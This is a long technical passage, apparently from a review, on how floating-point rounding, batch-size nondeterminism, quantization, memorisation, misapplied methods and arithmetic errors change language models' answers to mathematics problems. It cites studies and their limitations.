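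Marking the steps as well as the final answer separates wrong methods from wrong arithmetic. Wang and colleagues did this for *MedCalc-Bench*, a set of medical calculations that originally accepted final answers within 5% of the correct value. They counted a solution as correct only if the formula, the values taken from the patient's notes, the arithmetic and the final answer were all right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Some of that fall may come from a tighter error tolerance or from mistakes by the language model that judged the steps. The researchers compared that model's judgments with those of human markers on only 46 questions.

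## Can the arithmetic that runs the model change its answer?

The same model can solve a problem on one computer and fail it on another, even when the prompt is identical and the software always picks the highest-scoring token. The cause is rounding in the model's internal calculations, which happens regardless of how many digits the question asks for. With the usual 16-bit formats, this rounding changes some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and average accuracy seems to stay about the same. Storing each of the model's weights in 4 bits or fewer can also lower average accuracy, especially for small models on hard mathematics.

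### Three formats

A floating-point format is a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some hold the exponent, which sets the range, and the rest hold the significant digits.

| Format | Exponent bits | Significant bits | Largest number | Next number after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 24 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 11 | 65,504 | 1.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 8 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 |

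The significant bits include a leading 1 that the computer doesn't need to store. BF16 covers about the same range as FP32 but has only two or three decimal digits of precision. FP16 has about three digits but a much smaller range.

The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers grows with their size. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can store only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 is halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Chips often keep running totals in a wider format, which makes such errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

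Rounding can also erase the difference between two candidate tokens. Between 16 and 32, BF16 values are 0.125 apart, so scores of 20.10 and 20.15 both round to 20.125. The choice between the tokens then depends on an arbitrary rule, such as picking the one with the lower ID. FP16 values in this range are about 0.016 apart, so the two scores would remain different.

### From a busy server to a different line of working

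A server usually processes many users' requests together in a batch. Its processor, a GPU, runs a small program called a kernel for each operation, such as multiplying two matrices. If the batch is large, each core of the GPU can add up a whole row of numbers by itself. If the batch is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum into parts and combines the subtotals. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

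Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that a model's answer to the same prompt can vary mainly because the batch size changes between requests, depending on how many other people are using the server. It says the common explanation, that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. When its author, Horace He, repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

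He also sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen model with greedy decoding and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, but each token depends on the ones before it, so a harmless difference can change the rest of the text.

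Changing the hardware has a similar effect. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that software selects different kernels for different GPU types, and these kernels add numbers in different orders.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such split in detail. In one run, a model gave the next token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. The first two probabilities have a ratio of 1.133, or e^0.125, so the score for "know" was 0.125 higher, which is exactly one BF16 step for scores between 16 and 32. Rounding alone could therefore decide which word came next.

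### How far can a score move?

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding under all 12 combinations of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table shows the standard deviation of each model's accuracy on AIME 2024 across the 12 combinations. Each of the 30 questions is worth 3.33 percentage points.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
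| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points (2.7 questions) | 5.74 points (1.7 questions) | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 points (1.4 questions) | 6.00 points (1.8 questions) | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points (0.5 questions) | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points (0.6 questions) | 1.30 points (0.4 questions) | 0 |

The DeepSeek models are reasoning models, and their long working gives them more chances to reach a near-tie. The largest variation came from the Qwen-based model on four L40S GPUs in BF16, where changing only the batch size gave a standard deviation of 13.5 points over three runs. Since each run was scored out of 30 questions, the best and worst runs must have been seven or eight questions apart.

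The 9.15-point figure is probably high. If a coin toss decided each of the 30 questions, the standard deviation would be √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. A model presumably solves some questions every time and fails others every time, which would lower the standard deviation, so these 12 runs may have varied more than usual by chance. Even so, rounding alone could explain a drop of several points between two single greedy runs on AIME, one before and one after a change of names or numbers.

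Larger sets of problems give steadier scores. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the same DeepSeek model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.04 points, or about five questions. But the text of at least two of the 12 responses differed for 99.6% of the problems, with the first difference coming after an average of 65 tokens. In FP32, the responses differed for at most 6% of the problems.

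Averaging over many runs also makes scores more stable. Yuan and colleagues repeated the AIME test with random sampling instead of greedy decoding, using six combinations of batch size and GPU count. With 64 runs per combination, the averages had a standard deviation below 1 point for every model in every format. FP32 no longer had a consistent advantage, since the remaining variation came partly from the sampling. For the Qwen-based DeepSeek model, the standard deviation was 0.74 points in FP32 and 0.37 in BF16.

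### BF16 against FP16 on the same GPU

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (September 2026), Du, Khan and colleagues ran six small models, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, in both BF16 and FP16 on the same type of GPU, changing only the number format. The two formats produced different text for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task.

The researchers first ruled out other causes. Repeated runs in one format were identical to the last bit, so the differences didn't come from random sampling or an unstable kernel. Runs also agreed completely when both used FP32, but this is a weak control because it repeats the same calculation. In a more informative test, the researchers ran one set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training), stored in BF16, with BF16 arithmetic and with FP32 arithmetic. Only 42% of the responses matched, almost the same as the 41% for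 BF16 against FP16. Rounding during the calculation was therefore enough to cause the differences, even with identical stored weights.

Rounding errors built up inside the model on every prompt, but they changed the text only when two tokens had nearly equal scores. TinyLlama, the smallest model, gave different responses in the two formats on 59 of 100 school problems. In 30 of those, the top two scores were exactly tied in BF16 where the responses first differed. Digits were eight times as common among the changed tokens as expected, which is a particular concern for mathematics.

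Different text often leads to the same result. TinyLlama gave the same final answer in both formats to 58% of the school problems, although only 41% of its responses were identical. This agreement is weak evidence about correctness, because most of the matching answers must have been wrong. TinyLlama solved only about 2% of such problems in a larger test. A programming test is more useful because Qwen2.5-3B solved about half of the tasks. It wrote identical code for only 26% of the tasks, but its programs passed or failed together on 98%.

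Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B in BF16 and FP16 on the same 100 school mathematics problems, and some of its answers did change between right and wrong. It solved 18 problems in both formats, 9 only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, for total scores of 27% and 28%. These totals give no sign that either format is worse, but the model failed in FP16 on 9 of the 27 problems it solved in BF16, a capability-loss rate of 33%. Hao and colleagues found similar rates with different models on Putnam problems after renaming variables.

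Greedy runs repeated on the same machine may match perfectly even when a different number format or a busier server could change the answers, which complicates the repeat-run baseline.

The 33% is probably not typical. Du and colleagues used a bare prompt and limited responses to 256 tokens, and Qwen solved few of the problems. When Llama-3.2-3B had its usual prompt format and solved 66% of the problems, only 2% changed between right and wrong. They did not measure how often this happens in large models.

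### Storing a model in fewer bits

Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes in BF16 but about 16 in a 4-bit format. Developers can also quantize activations, the intermediate results the model calculates as it runs.

A 4-bit integer can take 16 values. Suppose the weights in one block range from −0.30 to 0.45. The 16 values are then 0.05 apart (0.75/15), and a weight of 0.17 is rounded to 0.15. With 8 bits there are 256 values, only about 0.003 apart. A single outlier can make 4-bit rounding much less accurate. If the block also contained a weight of 3.00, the gap would grow to 0.22, and all the original weights would be rounded to just four values. Quantization methods therefore use small blocks, each with its own scale, and rearrange or adjust the numbers to limit outliers.

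This rounding can lower accuracy on average, unlike a change of batch size. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested reasoning models on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The table shows how the average score changed from BF16 for four sizes of the Qwen-based DeepSeek models, using the researchers' preferred quantization methods. "Throughout" means they quantized both weights and activations.

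| Parameters | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights | 8 bits throughout | 4 bits throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | −1.4 | −16.6 | −0.4 | −10.3 |
| 7 billion | −1.1 | −6.8 | +0.9 | −10.4 |
| 14 billion | −1.9 | −5.3 | −1.3 | −4.5 |
| 32 billion | −0.8 | −3.2 | +0.1 | −2.3 |

Using 8 bits throughout, or 4 bits for the weights alone, caused little or no loss in performance. Reducing the precision further made all the models worse, especially the small ones.

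Liu and colleagues also report that lower precision reduces accuracy more on harder problems. With 4 bits throughout, the 32-billion-parameter model lost 4.2 points on 120 AIME problems, 1.4 on MATH-500 and none on GSM8K. The AIME loss is only five questions, which is weak evidence on its own. The 7-billion-parameter model solved six more AIME questions after one method reduced its weights to 4 bits, presumably by chance. But with 4 bits throughout, the same model lost 20 points on AIME, 11.8 on MATH-500 and 0.6 on GSM8K. That AIME loss is 24 questions, which is much harder to explain by chance. Harder problems need longer working, so small errors have more opportunities to alter it.

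Newer models lose less accuracy at low precision. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of open models, averaged AIME 2026 scores over 32 attempts, which removes much of the variation between runs. With FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, the 32-billion-parameter model matched its BF16 average over seven benchmarks, and the 375-billion-parameter model stayed within 0.7 points of its BF16 score on every benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 1.2 points on average, mostly on AIME and a programming test. NVFP4, a 4-bit format from the chipmaker NVIDIA, lowered the largest model's score by 0.6 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 1.1.

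An average over several benchmarks can hide a larger loss in mathematics. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared the 16-bit (BF16) and 4-bit (NVFP4) versions of the older Llama-3.1-8B on 200 questions from each of two tests, with five runs. The 4-bit version's accuracy was 3.8 points lower on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and 1.3 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The paper warns that a small loss on one knowledge test isn't enough to approve a 4-bit model for mathematics or code.

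The result also depends on the quantization method, not only on the number of bits. In *CodeQuant2* (2026), two related methods both gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, but the model scored 63.8% on AIME 2026 with one and 69.2% with the other. The gap is less than two questions, but it is larger than the average losses that *K2-Horizon* reports.

### What low precision rules out in theory

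In *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved that precision limits the arithmetic that can be done by a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their theorem covers transformers that have a fixed number of layers and write the digits of an answer without any working. It compares constant precision, where the numbers inside the model have the same few bits however long the problem is, with logarithmic precision, where the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the problem's length. Logarithmic precision provides enough bits to count the tokens in the problem, which takes about 17 bits for 100,000 tokens.

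The table shows how wide the network must be, meaning how many numbers it uses to represent each token.

| Task | Constant precision | Logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|
| Add two n-digit numbers | Width proportional to n² is enough | A fixed width is enough |
| Add k numbers of up to n digits | No polynomial in n and k is enough | A fixed width is enough |
| Multiply two n-digit numbers | No polynomial in n is enough | Width proportional to n² is enough |

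The proof considers the case where all k numbers are either 0 or 1. Their sum is the number of ones, so a network that can add them can also determine whether more than half are ones. In the 1980s, mathematicians proved that a class of circuits called AC⁰, which have a fixed depth and a polynomial number of components, cannot do this for inputs of every length. A constant-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can compute only what these circuits can, so it can't do the addition either. Multiplication fails for a related reason, since it involves adding many partial products.

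The earlier example of BF16 rounding illustrates the problem. A BF16 counter that adds one at a time gets stuck at 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. An FP16 counter gets stuck at 2,048 and an FP32 counter at 16,777,216. A network can avoid this by spreading the count over many numbers, but the theorem shows that the required width grows impractically fast.

The theorem describes what happens as problems get longer without limit, so it doesn't show that a particular model will fail on ten-digit numbers. It also doesn't define which real formats count as constant precision. Feng and colleagues put 4-bit and 8-bit formats in that group and treat FP32 as logarithmic precision. They use BF16 as the low-precision format in one experiment and as the higher-precision format in another.

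In the first experiment, they trained small transformers with three or five layers on arithmetic alone. Both FP32 and BF16 models could add two numbers of up to 32 digits with over 94% accuracy. When adding three numbers or multiplying, BF16 models became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, while FP32 models did far better. But the theorem doesn't predict a failure with three numbers, because it allows low-precision transformers to add two numbers, and a model could add the first two and then the third. The BF16 models may have failed to learn a method that they had enough precision to carry out.

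In the second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B lost up to about 20 points on adding three numbers when the researchers used AWQ to reduce it from BF16 to 4 bits. This is useful evidence about quantization, but it doesn't test the theorem either, because AWQ quantizes only the weights, while the theorem concerns the precision of the intermediate results.

Enough written working can remove the limit. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that constant-precision transformers stay within AC⁰ even with a very short working, one that grows with the logarithm of the problem's length. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, allow as many steps of working as the calculation needs and let the network's depth and width grow slowly with the length of the text. They prove that such transformers can perform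 any computation that an ordinary computer program can, up to a chosen length. In their construction, BF16 is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

They also trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out a search. Moving from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference, while making the model larger clearly helped. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026) argues that models can't be relying on the finest digits of their calculations, because developers routinely train them in a higher precision and then quantize them without a catastrophic loss. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect errors when a low-precision model does long sums without writing out the steps, but it doesn't explain why a reasoning model in BF16 gets an AIME question wrong.

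### Making the arithmetic repeatable

The simplest remedy for differences between runs is to calculate in FP32. According to Yuan and colleagues, this doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and its responses differed across hardware and batch sizes for fewer than 3.4% of problems.

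Du and colleagues recalculated the final scores in FP32 only when the top two were within 0.001 of each other. This raised the share of identical TinyLlama responses on school problems from 41% to 63% and increased running time by less than 4%. Recalculating the scores at every step did slightly worse (60%) and took about 2.5 times as long. The benefit of the selective method disappeared with batches of eight or more, when errors from earlier layers dominated, and almost disappeared when the whole model ran in FP8.

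Batch-invariant kernels make responses repeatable without higher precision. They always add the numbers for a given request in the same order, whatever the size of the batch, so the rounding is the same each time. With these kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's responses about Feynman were identical. They are slower, because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to split each sum. A test of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described how LMSYS had built the kernels into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

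These kernels can still give different results on different types of GPU. Cooper and colleagues extend the idea by making the order of addition depend only on the matrices' dimensions, so every GPU performs the same sequence of operations in the layers that multiply by the model's weights.

None of these methods makes a model better at mathematics, and a repeatable system may give the same wrong answer every time. For benchmark scores, Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with many runs and error bars if the computing budget allows it, and FP32 when using a single greedy run.

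Repeatable arithmetic is also useful in training. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the model's solutions and another calculates how to adjust its weights. If the two programs round differently, the solutions effectively come from a slightly different model than the one being trained. In an experiment on mathematics problems, Thinking Machines Lab found that the model's reward collapsed partway through training without a correction for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the two programs matched to the last bit, and also when they differed but a standard statistical correction was used.

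Developers can train a quantized model in the format they plan to use, so that its weights adapt to the rounding. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), a Qwen3-8B model fine-tuned in NVFP4 did as well as one fine-tuned in BF16 on AIME 2024 and 2025, with scores averaged over 32 runs. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a related method, in which a quantized model learns to imitate the original. Across 35 benchmarks, the quantized model kept a median of 99.4% to 99.5% of the original's accuracy, depending on how it stored intermediate results. Accuracy on individual benchmarks may have fallen further, so anyone who needs the model for mathematics should check those scores separately.

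## Why do small changes break answers?

A model that fails a changed problem may have memorised the original, applied the original's method where it no longer works, miscalculated, or lost track of what each name stands for. The new problem may also be longer or harder. One model can fail for different reasons on different problems, but each cause should produce a different pattern of failures. The pendulum problem shows what these patterns might look like.

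| Explanation | A wrong answer it could produce | Where failures should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised problem | 2.84 s for a length of 2.37 m | On problems in the training data, but not on new ones |
| Misapplied method | 2.84 s for a release from 60° | Where the old method stops working, even if the new problem is easier |
| Weak arithmetic | 2π√(2.37/9.81) = 3.19 s | On larger or untidier numbers, after a correct set-up |
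| Lost names | 13.9 s, from swapping L and g | On renamed problems with the same numbers |
| Longer or harder problem | Almost anything | On any problem of that length and difficulty, including new ones |

### Memorised problems

A simple way to look for memorised problems is to show a model part of one and see if it can write the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly without having seen the full question. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newly released benchmark, neither model completed any problems. A related Qwen model was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", and gave the correct answer, 7.

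Qwen2.5-Math-7B also completed 42% of a set of AMC problems, which may be why it lost 14 points when Yao and colleagues changed the numbers in AMC problems. It completed 20% of AIME 2024 and none of AIME 2025, which fits the larger drops that *VeRA* found on AIME 2024.

Recognising a problem doesn't prove that a model depends on having seen it. *MATH-Perturb* offers a better test, because Huang and colleagues report separate results for 164 original problems from a public training set and 115 from the matching test set, which developers are supposed to leave out of training. On the simple variants, which the original method still solves, the average accuracy of the 18 models fell by 4.2 points for training-set problems and by less than 0.2 points for test-set problems. The accuracy of MetaMath-13B, an older mathematics model, fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training-set problems and rose from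 5.2% to 7.8% on the test-set problems. Without MetaMath, the average fall on the training-set problems is about 3 points. All the models answered the same questions, so a few awkward edits could have affected the averages, but a larger fall on training-set problems is what we would expect from memorisation.

Problems can also leak into training during reinforcement learning. These leaks are harder to detect because the usual methods measure the probability a model assigns to a text, while reinforcement learning rewards right answers rather than reproducing text. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) instead examined the model's internal states, which are the lists of numbers, one per token, that the model updates at each layer as it processes text.

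LaRA starts with a question and a set of similar questions. It blanks out key information in all of them and measures three things at each layer:

- how far the question's internal state moves, compared with the similar questions
- whether it moves in the same direction as theirs
- how much the state varies when the blanked question is reworded

Gwak and colleagues expected missing information to affect memorised questions strongly and rewording to affect them very little. The final score averages the three measures over all layers.

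They tested three models on 30 problems used in each model's reinforcement learning and 30 from AIME 2026, which none of the models had seen. If the score is useless, a randomly chosen training problem will outscore a randomly chosen unseen one 50% of the time. This happened 80% of the time for LIMR, 63% for Eurus and 54% for Olmo. With so few problems, chance can easily move such a figure by 7 or 8 points, so only the LIMR result is clearly better than guessing. For Eurus, a simpler check of how predictable the text was to the model did better, at 68%. The unseen problems all came from one contest, so the score may partly reflect differences in style.

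LaRA needs access to a model's internal states, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. It also detects only exposure, and Gwak and colleagues did not test whether the problems it flags are the ones that models get wrong after a change.

### Methods that no longer fit

The hard variants in *MATH-Perturb* look almost the same as the original problems but need a different method. *MATH-Perturb* reports that accuracy is lower on the hard variants than on the simple ones, by 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Compared with the originals, the drops are 15.8 and 14.3 points.

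Memorisation explains little of the drop in accuracy on the hard variants. Averaged over the 18 models, accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the original problem was in the training set and 18.2 points when it was in the test set, a small difference. The remaining explanations are misapplied methods and difficulty, and the hard variants are harder in themselves. Huang and colleagues asked for problems that need deeper understanding and harder skills, so annotators raised the degree of polynomials, made numbers too large for trial and error, or removed a symmetry that had simplified the original.

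The researchers read 20 of o1-mini's wrong solutions and attributed 40% of the errors to memorised methods or goals. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly two-thirds. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they estimated 25%.

One original problem is to find all integers n for which ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The hard variant changes the 4 to 9 and the 2 in n/2 to 3, and requires only the smallest n, which is 10. o1-mini found 10 and 13 and gave both, as if it still had to find every solution. The old goal made this mistake more likely, but in the researchers' 20 runs of the problem, o1-mini made it five times and was right the other 15.

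Models rarely repeated the answer to the original problem. Only 9 of o1-mini's 60 wrong answers on the hard variants matched it, and for most models the share of wrong answers that did was below 10%. Checking only for the old answer would therefore miss most cases where a model misapplied a method.

When the prompt included the original problem and its solution, o1-mini solved 24 hard variants that it had previously failed but failed 24 that it had previously solved. Huang and colleagues infer that the model both learns from the example and is misled by it. Some of these results would probably have changed in a repeat run with the same prompt. The original problem was nearly always a more helpful example than a random problem on the same topic.

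Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, avoided the difficulty problem by making famous puzzles trivial. In the Fibonacci puzzle, for example, the solver calculates how a population grows from one pair of rabbits. In the altered version the pair is permanently infertile, so the population never changes. One reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the Fibonacci sequence.

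Several of the models can answer with or without a long chain of thought. The table shows their accuracy on 80 altered puzzles.

| Model | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

Some altered puzzles are easier than the originals, so greater difficulty can't explain failures on them. Misreading doesn't explain most of these failures either. With long reasoning, Qwen3-32B understood the altered conditions 96% of the time, according to a language model that checked the early part of each response.

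In a second experiment, cutting Qwen3-32B's reasoning short raised its accuracy from 29.6% to 51.5% on 34 AIME problems with an unusual added condition, but lowered it from 72.8% to 28.7% on the original problems. The altered problems evidently needed less reasoning, and the extra reasoning often led the model back to a familiar solution.

As with redefined symbols, some of these failures may arise from reasonable doubts about the question. A reader might reasonably suspect a typing error in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle labelled "not a Tower of Hanoi problem". When Jang and colleagues added hints to the altered AIME problems to discourage such second-guessing, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose to between 36% and 43%. Doubts about the question therefore seem to explain part of the effect, but the model still did far worse than on the original problems.

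### Right formula, wrong number

*Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2025) tested the arithmetic explanation by sorting wrong solutions into two kinds. The study turned 250 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 2,000 variants of each, half with numbers from 1 to 99 and half with numbers up to 9,999.

In one problem template, Fabian buys x kilograms of apples at $z per kilogram and y packs of sugar that each cost $p less, so the total is xz + (z − p)y. If x is 37, z is 48, y is 26 and p is 9, the correct total is 1,776 + 1,014 = $2,790. A model that writes 37 × 48 = 1,766 has made a calculation error, while one that charges $48 for each pack of sugar has made a reasoning error. A second language model separated the two kinds of error by replacing the numbers in each wrong solution with the template's letters. If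 the resulting formula was correct, the error had to be in the calculation.

The table shows the averages for six open models, as shares of all solutions.

| Numbers | Correct | Calculation error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| 1 to 99 | 68% | 17.9% | 14.1% |
| 1 to 9,999 | 36% | 44.8% | 19.2% |

Calculation errors account for about four-fifths of the extra mistakes in both sets of variants. In these cases, the models kept the right method but got the arithmetic wrong, possibly in part because of how tokenizers group digits. Reasoning errors also became more common, even with numbers below 100, so arithmetic doesn't explain all of the extra mistakes.

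The split is approximate, because the second model successfully converted only about 90% of solutions in a preliminary test. Hao and colleagues also point out that "reasoning error" is a broad category, which doesn't separate a lost variable name from a failure to adapt a plan. Memorisation may also be involved, because the originals came from GSM8K's public training set, and a model that has memorised a worked solution can answer without calculating.

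Arithmetic seems to matter less when the numbers change less, as in GSM-Symbolic, where calculation slips explained only a small part of Gemma2-9B's fall.

Arithmetic errors matter most when models can't write out their working. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked models either to write the expression for a problem or to evaluate a given expression. Without written working, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models made fewer errors in writing expressions than in evaluating them. Allowing written working raised accuracy by an average of 59 points on evaluation and 7 points on writing expressions with letters instead of numbers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that arithmetic may therefore cause many of the reported drops in accuracy on changed problems. This inference is uncertain because most robustness tests let models write out their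 working, which removes much of the weakness in arithmetic.

### Lost names and longer problems

There is less direct evidence that models lose track of names. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines how a model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" matches each person with the right food. Experiments that swapped internal states between prompts showed that certain middle layers carry the information the model uses to retrieve the match. A fault in those layers could make a model confuse L with g, but the experiments don't show how often this happens in mathematics. The experiments with renamed Putnam problems suggest that losing track of names was not the main cause of failure on those problems.

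Length can cause failures even when a model knows what to do. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models became less accurate as a task grew longer, even though they had been given the plan and the necessary knowledge. Earlier mistakes also made later ones more likely, so errors accumulated faster than a constant rate per step would predict. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models failed at similar points in puzzles whether or not they had been given the algorithm. But it found that models sometimes made their first mistake earlier in a larger puzzle than in a smaller one. Length alone wouldn't explain this, because at a constant error rate the first mistake should come after about the same number of steps in both.

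Extra difficulty lowers scores too. When *RIDE* (2025) made problems harder, models lost an average of 21.7% of their accuracy, and GPT-5 was among those affected. Harder variants can lower scores even for a solver with no training data, as SymPy's drop on ASyMOB shows.

### What activation patching shows

*Fragile Reasoning* looks for causes inside three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It uses 677 pairs of GSM8K problems. The two problems in each pair differ only in people's names or in how numbers are written, such as "$5" and "5 dollars". The table shows the share of pairs in which the model solved the original but failed the variant.

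| Model | All pairs | New names | Reworded numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

Neither edit makes the mathematics harder or changes the method. Mistral's 63.1% loss is suspiciously high. It implies that the model solved at least 63.1% of the original problems, but a later version scored only 62.0% on the GSM8K problems that Yang and colleagues used. An almost invisible edit would therefore have made Mistral fail nearly every problem it could solve. A marking fault could produce the same result, for instance if the new wording led the model to answer "13 dollars" and the software accepted only "13". The name swaps are more reliable evidence, although they have no baseline showing how much results vary between repeated runs.

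To find where the failures arise, the researchers used activation patching, which transplants internal states from one run of a model into another. *Lost in Reordering* (2026), which applies the technique to questions in Hindi and Malayalam, calls the runs clean, perturbed and patched. An example based on the experiments of Cheng and colleagues shows the steps:

1. In the clean run, the model reads that someone has 5 apples and buys 3. The software saves the internal state at every layer.
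2. In the perturbed run, the person has 5 apples and eats 3, so the answer changes from 8 to 2.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the second problem again, but the software overwrites the state at one layer with the saved one. The later layers continue from there.
4. The researchers measure how far the answer has moved back towards 8, then repeat the third step for each layer.

Suppose the model scores "8" above "2" by 4 in the clean run, below it by 3 in the perturbed run, and above it by 2.6 in the patched run. The patch restored (2.6 + 3)/(4 + 3), or 80%, of the difference.

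In Llama-3 8B, the choice between adding and subtracting appeared around layers 13 and 14, the numbers followed around layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at layer 18. The researchers could tell these stages apart because each pair of problems differed only in the operation or only in the numbers. When they copied the model's internal state from a problem about x − y into one about 5 + 3, its answer changed from 8 to 2. Setting up the problem and doing the arithmetic are therefore partly separate steps inside the model, and either could fail alone.

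In *Fragile Reasoning*, the researchers took 60 failures per model and patched the tokens that differed between the two versions of the problem. This restored the correct answer in 43 of Llama's failures, 3 of Mistral's and none of Qwen's. They conclude that Llama's failures pass through a narrow set of layers, while Mistral's and Qwen's are spread widely.

Another of their experiments weakens that conclusion. They switched off one component of one layer at a time, without copying in anything from the original problem. Switching off the components that process each token separately repaired 46 of Llama's 60 failures, more than patching did, and 29 of Qwen's. If switching off part of the model works as well as restoring the right information, many of these answers may have been so close to changing that almost any disturbance could change them.

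Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Hard or Just Unreached?*, took mathematics problems that models had failed in six random attempts and tried greedy decoding plus five small changes to the models' internal states. This solved between 10% and 23% of the problems, while greedy decoding alone solved at most 6%. The result is another reason for caution, because some of a patch's effect may come from disturbance alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) includes a control for this, with random states inserted in place of real ones.

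The attempted repairs in *Fragile Reasoning* had modest effects. Adding the average difference between the original and changed states fixed 12.2% of Llama's failures, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. This order roughly fits the theory that Llama's failures are easier to isolate, but the gap between Llama and Qwen could be chance. The analysis also focuses on the token where the model gives its answer, but in a written solution the decisive mistake may come many steps earlier.

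### From small models to large ones

Results from models with about 7 billion parameters are a poor guide to how larger models work internally. Patching repaired 72%, 5% and 0% of failures in three such models, so the findings don't carry over even between models of nearly the same size.

Patching results can also vary with model size within one model family. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested whether transplanting the state of a line's last word would change the rhyme in the next line. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the effect was barely distinguishable from zero. At its strongest layer, it reached 0.48 with 4 billion parameters and 0.74 with 32 billion. Rhyming is a different task, and the test used only five pairs of prompts, but the results show that a mechanism that is clear in a large model can be hard to find in a smaller one.

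The mix of causes probably also changes with model strength. When Aravindan and Kejriwal inserted an arithmetic mistake into a partial solution, accuracy fell by 35 points for Llama 3.1 8B but by only 7 for GPT-5.2 and 3 for Qwen3 235B. Huang and colleagues found that basic slips and gaps in knowledge were more common in weaker models, so misapplied methods were more prominent among the errors of stronger ones. Tests on small models may therefore overstate how much arithmetic contributes to the failures of large ones.

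### What each kind of evidence can rule out

| Evidence | Explanation it counts against | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on an easier variant | Greater difficulty | The infertile rabbits |
| A fall almost only on problems used in training | Harder numbers as the main cause | Simple variants in *MATH-Perturb* |
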